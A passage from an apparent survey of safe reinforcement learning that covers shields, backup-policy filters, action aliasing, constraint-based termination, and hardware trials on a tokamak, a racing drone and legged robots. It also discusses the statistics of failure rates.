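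A second set of rules depends on the robot's history. When the shield stops a robot from hitting a wall, the robot can get stuck in front of it, turning back and forth. To prevent this, the shield keeps a queue of recent positions, headings and actions, sorted into grid cells, and forbids the robot to repeat an action from the same cell while the earlier one is still in the queue. These rules help the robot finish its task but do not directly affect collisions.

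Rules about the past can make the realizability check run forever. If a formula can refer to the previous value of a continuous variable, and through it to earlier values, no algorithm can decide every case. Kim and colleagues instead predict the next state from the current state and action, and they prove that the check always finishes if the current values fully determine the relevant next values. Wind would satisfy this condition only if the robot could measure it before acting.

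The check must cover every combination of sensor readings and queue contents in the stated range. Kim and colleagues also ran the shield without this check for 500 episodes per setting and counted the episodes in which the shield found no permitted action.

| Queue length | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

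With 30 cells and a queue of 100 entries, the shield never failed in testing, but the check showed that it could. If the grid has only 30 cells, a queue of 100 is long enough to block all of them in the same place. For the other experiments, Kim and colleagues used a setting that passed the check. The paper gives this setting as a queue of 30 with 13 cells, but judging by the table, they probably meant a queue of 13 with 30 cells.

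### Results with and without the shield

The shield was tested on two fully trained experts, two partly trained policies, and a "blind" policy, which is the first expert without its distance readings. Each entry gives the success rate, then the collision rate, over 500 runs. The last column gives results with an added optimiser that picks the permitted action whose turn is closest to the one the policy proposed.

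| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | With optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Expert B | 88%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Moderate A | 77%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 79%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
| Moderate B | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Blind | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

Removing collisions lowers the trained policies' success rates by at most one percentage point, and adding the loop rules raises them above their original levels. The blind policy benefits most, but with the collision rules alone it still fails in 60% of runs, because the shield turns most of its crashes into time-outs. Choosing the nearest safe action instead of any safe action raises the blind policy's success rate from 47% to 69%, so the quality of the correction matters a lot when the policy is bad.

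The 1% of collisions in the bottom row happened despite the proof. Kim and colleagues attribute them to obstacles that the sensors missed. With readings 15 degrees apart, neighbouring beams are 26 cm apart at a distance of 1 metre, so a narrow post can stand between them. The proof covers only what the robot measures, so the designer has to ensure that the sensors detect the obstacles.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained Lagrangian PPO on the same task and kept the best five of 50 models. These collided in 5% to 9% of runs, slightly more often than the ordinary experts. In a separate test, four simulated agents that had not learned to avoid each other had to swap sides without coming too close to one another. The shield reduced their collision rate from 35–49% to zero and raised their success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%. Every agent's position was known in this test, so there were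 no blind spots.

### The running time of a shield

In Corsi and colleagues' particle task, a shield eliminated the collisions of all five agents. It changed only 5% to 11% of their actions but had to check every action against 1,000 logical rules, which made each episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute.

Their remedy is to find out in advance where the policy needs no shield. A sampling program divides the range of inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not. The verifier then checks every region that looks safe, which took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent. The system merges the remaining regions, which numbered about 60,000 on average, and switches the shield on only inside them.

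| Task | Slowdown with the shield always on | Steps with the shield on, new method | Slowdown, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particle | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Robot navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The guarantee still holds in the particle task, because the verifier has proved that the policy's own actions obey the rules wherever the shield is off. In the navigation task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time, so the regions without a shield are only probably safe. The larger savings on that task therefore come with a weaker guarantee.

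### Why Drone2D has no shield

When Rodríguez and colleagues tried to build a shield for Drone2D, the software found that the specification was unrealizable, which agrees with the earlier worst-case calculation. That result alone does not help a designer fix the specification, and the adversary's complete strategy is usually too large to read, so they search for short examples of how the controller loses.

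They write out the rules for k steps and ask a solver one of two questions. An *unconditional* explanation is a fixed list of gusts that defeats every possible response:

there are gusts w₀, …, wₖ₋₁ such that for all actions a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ the drone breaks a rule

In a *conditional* explanation, each gust may depend on what the drone has done so far:

there is a w₀ such that for all a₀ there is a w₁ such that for all a₁ … the drone breaks a rule

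Both kinds of explanation exist in Drone2D. Rodríguez and colleagues show them as drawings without numbers, but similar ones are easy to construct from the printed equations. Suppose the drone is at (9.05, 8), just to the right of a circle. A single gust of 0.6 to the left puts the drone inside the circle, even if the drone pushes right with full force and also moves up or down, so this is an unconditional explanation of length one.

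In the middle of the corridor, the drone can escape a steady wind to the right, because it can fly out of the lower end in seven steps and has 15 before it touches the circle. To stop it, the wind has to cancel each vertical move, so the wind's direction depends on the drone's actions and the explanation is conditional.

The search for fixed lists is faster but may find nothing, even when the specification is unrealizable. The conditional search finds an explanation for every unrealizable safety rule if it covers enough steps. On the industrial specifications Rodríguez and colleagues used to measure speed, the faster of their two methods searched for fixed lists of 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds. Conditional searches of only 10 steps took six minutes to an hour and a half.

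The two kinds of explanation suggest different repairs. If one fixed gust makes every action fail, the wind is too strong for the motors. The designer can assume a lower limit on gusts, fit stronger motors or keep the drone further from the circles. If the wind can cause failure only by changing direction in response to the drone, the designer can exclude changes that real wind does not make, for example by limiting how much it may vary from one step to the next.

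In Drone2D, a limit on changes in the wind would not be enough, because a steady wind of 0.6 still overpowers the drone. The designer would also need to limit the wind's strength, for example with the earlier cap of 0.5. Any such repair depends on an assumption about the weather. With the wind as printed, a gust exceeds 0.5 on at least one axis in about 31% of steps, so a shield that relies on this cap would lose its guarantee almost at once. Rodríguez and colleagues do not report a repaired specification.

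### Proving safety through a backup policy

Barrier functions and logical games become difficult as the number of state variables grows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* presents PS2-RL, a method that needs a proof only for a small *base set*. For a drone, this could be a set of states close to hovering that a simple linear controller provably keeps it within. A *backup policy* steers the drone into the base set from further away. Before each action, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. The state is safe if the simulated path reaches the base set within a fixed time without breaking a rule.

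The smallest margin along this path is the barrier function. For the car, the backup policy is full braking, and the base set contains the states where the car is stationary in front of the wall. From 12 metres at 10 m/s, the simulated car stops 2 metres short, which gives the same value of B as the formula. The backup policy can be a neural network and needs no proof of its own, because the filter checks its path each time. A poor backup policy only makes the safe set smaller.

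Training has two phases. The first trains the backup policy, assigning a value of βᴺ (with β < 1) for safely reaching the base set in N steps and zero for failing to reach it. This favours quick returns, which enlarge the safe set. The second phase trains the task policy with the filter as its last layer.

The paper tests this on two tasks in which the target path deliberately leaves the safe set. A vehicle has to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables has to follow a loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but must stay below a ceiling at 3 metres. The table gives the typical tracking error over ten seeds and the share of 10,000 test episodes without a violation.

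| Method | Vehicle error | Vehicle, safe episodes | Quadrotor error | Quadrotor, safe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Lagrangian SAC | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Barrier function filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
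| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

No safe vehicle can follow the curve exactly. A vehicle that followed it perfectly up to the limit and then stayed on the limit would have an error of about 0.35 metres, so PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres is fairly close to the best possible.

The penalty of 1,000 did surprisingly well on safety, with no violations for the vehicle and a worst ceiling breach of 4 millimetres for the quadrotor. PS2-RL's measurable advantage over a large penalty in these tests is therefore mainly better tracking, with about half the error on both tasks. It also has a formal guarantee. A penalty between the two tested values might offer a better compromise.

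Model predictive shielding also relies on simulated recoveries and has its own safety argument, but it violated the safety constraints in 2.2% of vehicle episodes. When it finds no recovery, it falls back on a controller that may not be safe from that state. The barrier filter was safe on both tasks but tracked poorly. On the quadrotor, its barrier condition allowed it to adjust only thrust, although tilting the drone would often have worked better.

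PS2-RL's proof assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and contain no randomness, so it does not cover wind. The filter checks the simulated path only at separate points in time, and its guarantee between those points depends on a fast enough control rate. Each decision takes little computing time, 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle and 0.62 milliseconds for the quadrotor on a graphics processor.

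*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) builds the protection into the policy network instead of adding a filter. It places a buffer zone in front of a straight boundary and forces the network to be an affine function of the state (linear plus a constant) in that zone. If the dynamics are also close to affine there, checking that the machine moves away from the boundary at the buffer's corners is enough to show that it does so everywhere in the buffer. The designer does not need equations for the dynamics, but does need a bound on how far they depart from affine. A circular region does not fit this method directly because its boundary is curved.

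### How a filter changes learning and reward

A filter hides the policy's mistakes from the learner. In the corridor example, pushes of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 all become 0.4, so they lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The reward therefore doesn't favor 0.5 over 1, and the agent can keep proposing unsafe actions for as long as the filter corrects them. The effect is visible in PS2-RL's quadrotor task, where removing the filter after training reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to zero.

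Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train an agent with a filter. The filter can be part of the environment, so that the agent learns about corrections only through their results. Or it can be the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how changing the proposed action would change the corrected one. They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. For algorithms that use random policies and learn one value per state, the individual updates are also identical.

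For TD3, whose policy is deterministic, the two arrangements differ. With the filter in the environment, an accurate value network assigns the same value to all the aliased actions, so the policy gets no direction in which to improve. With the filter in the policy, it gets none either, because changing a push from 1 to 0.9 does not change the corrected push of 0.4. Markgraf and colleagues expected TD3 to suffer more with the filter in the policy, since with the filter in the environment, errors in the learned value network can leave some slope for the policy to follow. In their experiments, with seven training runs on each of four tasks, several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. The filter in the environment did clearly better on three tasks and about equally well on the fourth.

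The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

w·(proposed action − corrected action)²

With w = 1, the penalties for the three pushes in the example are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.36, so the agent now has a reason to propose smaller pushes. When the filter is a layer of the policy, Markgraf and colleagues train a separate network to predict future penalties of this kind, whereas an older method penalises only the current correction. With the better of these two methods, the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

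However, the penalty changes the task. It helped most in balancing a pendulum or a quadrotor, where the best action is usually well inside the safe set. In a navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly reduced the return for the algorithm with random policies.

Whether an agent needs to train with its filter probably depends on how often the filter intervenes. Kim and colleagues added their shield only after training, and their expert policies lost almost no performance because those policies had already learned to avoid most collisions. PS2-RL's quadrotor follows a path that crosses the ceiling, so the filter must intervene on every loop. In that task, adding the filter after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse than training with the filter from the start.

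## Trials on physical machines

Proofs and simulations depend on a model of the machine, which may leave out sensor noise, delayed commands, and motor faults. Most of the agents in this section learned in simulation and then ran on hardware with their networks fixed. One agent, which drives a small race car, also learned on the car itself, so its mistakes in training caused real collisions.

### Tokamak plasma control

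A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. If control fails, the plasma can *disrupt*, or suddenly collapse, which may damage the vessel. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to control TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A network reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second.

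All training took place in a simulator. The forbidden states included excessive coil currents and conditions that the simulator models badly. Reaching one ended the episode with a large negative reward. Each ordinary step gave a reward of up to 0.01, so with γ = 0.99 the agent also lost up to 1 unit of discounted future reward by ending the episode. Because step rewards were never negative, the agent could not gain by ending an episode early, as it can in Drone2D.

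The reward at each step depended on how far the plasma's current, position and shape were from their targets. The task is to hold the plasma near those targets until time runs out, so a positive reward for closeness doesn't give the controller a reason to avoid finishing, as it can for a drone in flight.

One of the rules resembles a limit on time in an unsafe zone. A coil current must pass through zero to change direction, but TCV's power supplies can stick there and deliver no current for some time. Degrave and colleagues discouraged currents near zero in training, and the agent learned to avoid the fault by raising the voltage during the crossing.

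On the real machine, the networks produced six kinds of plasma, including one with two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. In the first demonstration, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 cm in shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. These results come from individual discharges, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Degrave and colleagues say their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and they recommend a fallback controller or an automatic cut-off for any tokamak that cannot tolerate a disruption.

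The follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), describes four new discharges. In one, the network had to bring two crossing points of the magnetic field close together. It succeeded, but the plasma then began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the network took over, about 5,800 decisions into the run.

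In a comparison of two of the other discharges, the controller that did better in simulation did worse on the machine. A stricter reward for accuracy cut the simulated shape error from 0.35 to 0.18 cm, but on TCV the error was 0.86 cm with the stricter reward and 0.70 cm without it. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. With one discharge per controller, the difference could also be chance.

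### Drone racing

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between a drone called Swift and three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven square gates. In training, the drone was forbidden to hit a gate, touch the ground or leave a box around the track. Any of these ended the episode with a penalty of 5.

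At each step, the drone's main reward was proportional to how much closer it had moved to the centre of the next gate, so it could not gain reward overall by circling in front of a gate. Passing a gate set a new target, and discounting favoured reaching that target quickly. The drone was also rewarded for keeping the next gate in its camera's view. No term rewarded keeping clear of the gates' edges, and a tighter line saves time.

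Swift trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes. Kaufmann and colleagues then flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds, measured the errors in its sensing and in the simulated physics, and continued training with those errors added. In simulated tests with realistic physics or sensor noise, Swift completed the track, but policies trained without the flight data could not complete a single lap.

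In the real races, Swift won 15 of 25. It lost four by hitting a gate, four by colliding with the opponent and two by being slower. The collisions with the opponent are weak evidence about the crash penalty, because Swift trained alone and could not detect another drone. Its training did penalize hitting gates, and the four losses from gate collisions amount to 16% of races. Since a race has 21 gates, that is a risk of about 0.8% per gate if every gate was equally dangerous.

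Kaufmann and colleagues note that human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, while Swift always flies to minimize its expected time. Swift's collision rate is therefore partly due to the task, and a slower drone trained with the same penalty might crash less.

### Termination with a probability

Both of these systems end the episode at the first violation. This becomes impractical when a robot has dozens of constraints, because an untrained robot is nearly always breaking one of them. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", instead let each violation set a *probability* of termination:

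δ = max over i of pᵢ·min{ 1, vᵢ/mᵢ }

Here vᵢ is how far the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it obeys the limit. The scale mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint.

The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, which on average has the same effect as stopping the robot with probability δ. The simulation continues, so the robot can practise recovering from a violation.

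For example, suppose a joint may apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque, recent violations have reached 1.2 newton-metres above the limit, and p is 0.25. A torque of 3.6 newton-metres then gives δ = 0.25·(0.6/1.2) = 0.125, so the robot keeps 87.5% of its future reward. The loss compounds at every step, so at 50 decisions a second, half a second at this torque (25 steps) leaves less than 4%. A long violation therefore reduces later rewards much more than a brief one, but five unsafe steps in a row reduce them by the same factor as five separate ones.

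As the robot improves, m falls, so small violations continue to matter. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for hard constraints, such as contact between the robot's body and the ground. For the other constraints, including torque, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Like ordinary termination, the method relies on nonnegative rewards.

In simulation on flat ground, the robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version of P3O, a penalty-based method, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Terminating at every violation, as Sun and colleagues proposed, earned no reward. Setting p to 1 for every constraint also earned none.

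Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran the trained policies on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. One version earned reward for following speed commands, and another treated following them as one more constraint. The researchers trained each version four times and gave every resulting policy ten attempts at each of four obstacles, or 160 attempts per version.

| Obstacle | Success, speed as reward | Time over torque limit | Success, speed as constraint | Time over torque limit |
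| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stairs, walking forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| High platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The version that violated the torque limit less often would not climb the stairs sideways. The other version crossed more obstacles but spent over three times as long above the limit, so the usual trade-off between task performance and safety appears on hardware too. Neither version stayed within the torque limit at every step.

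The figures cover only torque, not the rate of the body and knee contacts that training treated as hard constraints. Chane-Sane and colleagues tracked the robot's position with external cameras and supplied ground heights from a known map of the course, so the trial tested the robot's motors and balance but not its ability to see an obstacle.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

A safety filter can be hard to run on a walking robot because the robot's position estimates are noisy. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a control barrier filter only during training in simulation. The filter corrected unsafe actions, and a penalty taught the policy to stop proposing them. The policy then ran without the filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

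To see how the penalty works, suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle and walks towards it at 0.8 m/s. With α = 1 per second, the barrier condition allows an approach speed of at most 0.5 m/s, so the filter slows the robot by 0.3. The penalty has two parts. The first is the amount by which the proposal breaks the condition, here −0.3. The second depends on the size of the correction:

exp( −(0.3)²/σ² ) − 1

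With σ = 0.5, this is also about −0.3, for a total of −0.6. The second part cannot fall below −1, which keeps it from outweighing the task reward when a proposal is very bad. In the printed formula for the humanoid's obstacle task, the velocity term has the wrong sign and would penalise walking away from the obstacle. This is presumably a misprint, since the robot learned to avoid obstacles.

A simpler simulated task, in which a point without momentum moves among obstacles, shows what each part contributes. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

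| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with a filter but no penalty did worse without the filter than a policy with no safety training. This is what action aliasing predicts, because the filter had hidden the policy's mistakes. The penalty accounts for nearly all the success without a filter. Training with both the filter and the penalty gave a success rate of 92.7%, against 91.9% for the penalty alone, and that gap could easily be chance. Even for the combined method, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. With random disturbances added, the combined method did better than the penalty alone, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

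On hardware, the humanoid located obstacles with a depth camera and changed its course when an operator's command would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, relying on its joint and balance sensors to keep its swinging foot from hitting the next step. It climbed steps 0.3 metres high, but with a policy that lacked the safety training, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. Yang and colleagues do not report the number of runs or collisions, so the trial shows that the robot can do these things but not how often it fails.

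### Learning on a real race car

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a remote-controlled car on a real floor to reach a goal behind some tyres. The car made 60 decisions a second despite delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. The kinetic energy lost in collisions had a limit of 15 per episode, chosen to allow light contact with the tyres.

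A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 steps of real data, about seven minutes of driving. From these data, the algorithm learned five models of how the car moves. It then looked for the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost stayed within the budget under all five models. If the models give different predictions about whether a fast turn will hit a tyre, the algorithm uses the most pessimistic one. It also requires the car to visit situations where the models are uncertain, as far as the cost constraint allows, so that the models improve.

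The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its reward rose above that of the starting policy, and its cost, averaged over the three runs, stayed within the budget throughout. A version that used only the average cost prediction had higher costs during training. The published curves show averages, so individual episodes may have gone over the budget.

The method has a safety theorem, but it does not cover this trial. The theorem draws M possible models from a Gaussian process, a statistical description of the functions that fit the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of them is close to the truth if

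M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −n·(B²/2 + φ) ) )

where n is the number of state variables and B limits how far the initial model can be wrong. The number φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. For the car's seven state variables, with δ = 0.05 and both B and φ set to 1 for illustration, M is about 109,000. The car used five neural networks, a version that Vignola and colleagues call a heuristic. Even the full theorem bounds only the expected cost, so it would not rule out a hard collision.

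### How many clean runs are enough

Hardware trials are good at revealing common problems, but detecting rare failures takes far more runs. A delay that makes a controller unstable usually shows up within a few runs, and a single discharge gives thousands of measurements of tracking error. One failure also disproves a claim that a controller never fails.

As in simulated tests, n independent runs without a violation put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the risk p per run. At this limit, the chance of seeing no violations is only 5%:

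(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

On the forward stairs, one version of the Solo-12 controller succeeded in all 40 attempts, so at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be up to about 7%. Four separately trained policies made ten of those attempts each, and the limit for any one policy is 26%. Showing that a drone fails in fewer than one in a million ten-second flights would take three million flights without a failure, or almost a year of continuous flying.

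| Machine | Runs reported | Violations reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TCV tokamak, 2022 | Six main demonstrations | No failure rate |
| TCV tokamak, 2023 | 4 discharges | 1 disruption |
| Swift racing drone | 25 races | 4 losses from hitting a gate, 4 from hitting the opponent |
| Solo-12 four-legged robot | 160 attempts per version | Over the torque limit 0.5% or 1.7% of the time |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Not counted | Not counted |
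| Race car | 225 training episodes | Average cost within budget, light contact allowed |

Even when trials record violations, the true violation rate remains uncertain. Swift's four gate collisions in 25 races are compatible with a true collision rate of about 5% to 36%.

The 3/n limit also assumes that every run uses the same policy under the same range of conditions. The race car's policy changed after each episode, so even 225 clean episodes would not have put a 1.3% limit on the final policy's risk. Swift's cameras rely on the track looking as it did in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting can make the system fail. Clean flights in one hall would not measure that risk, however many there were.
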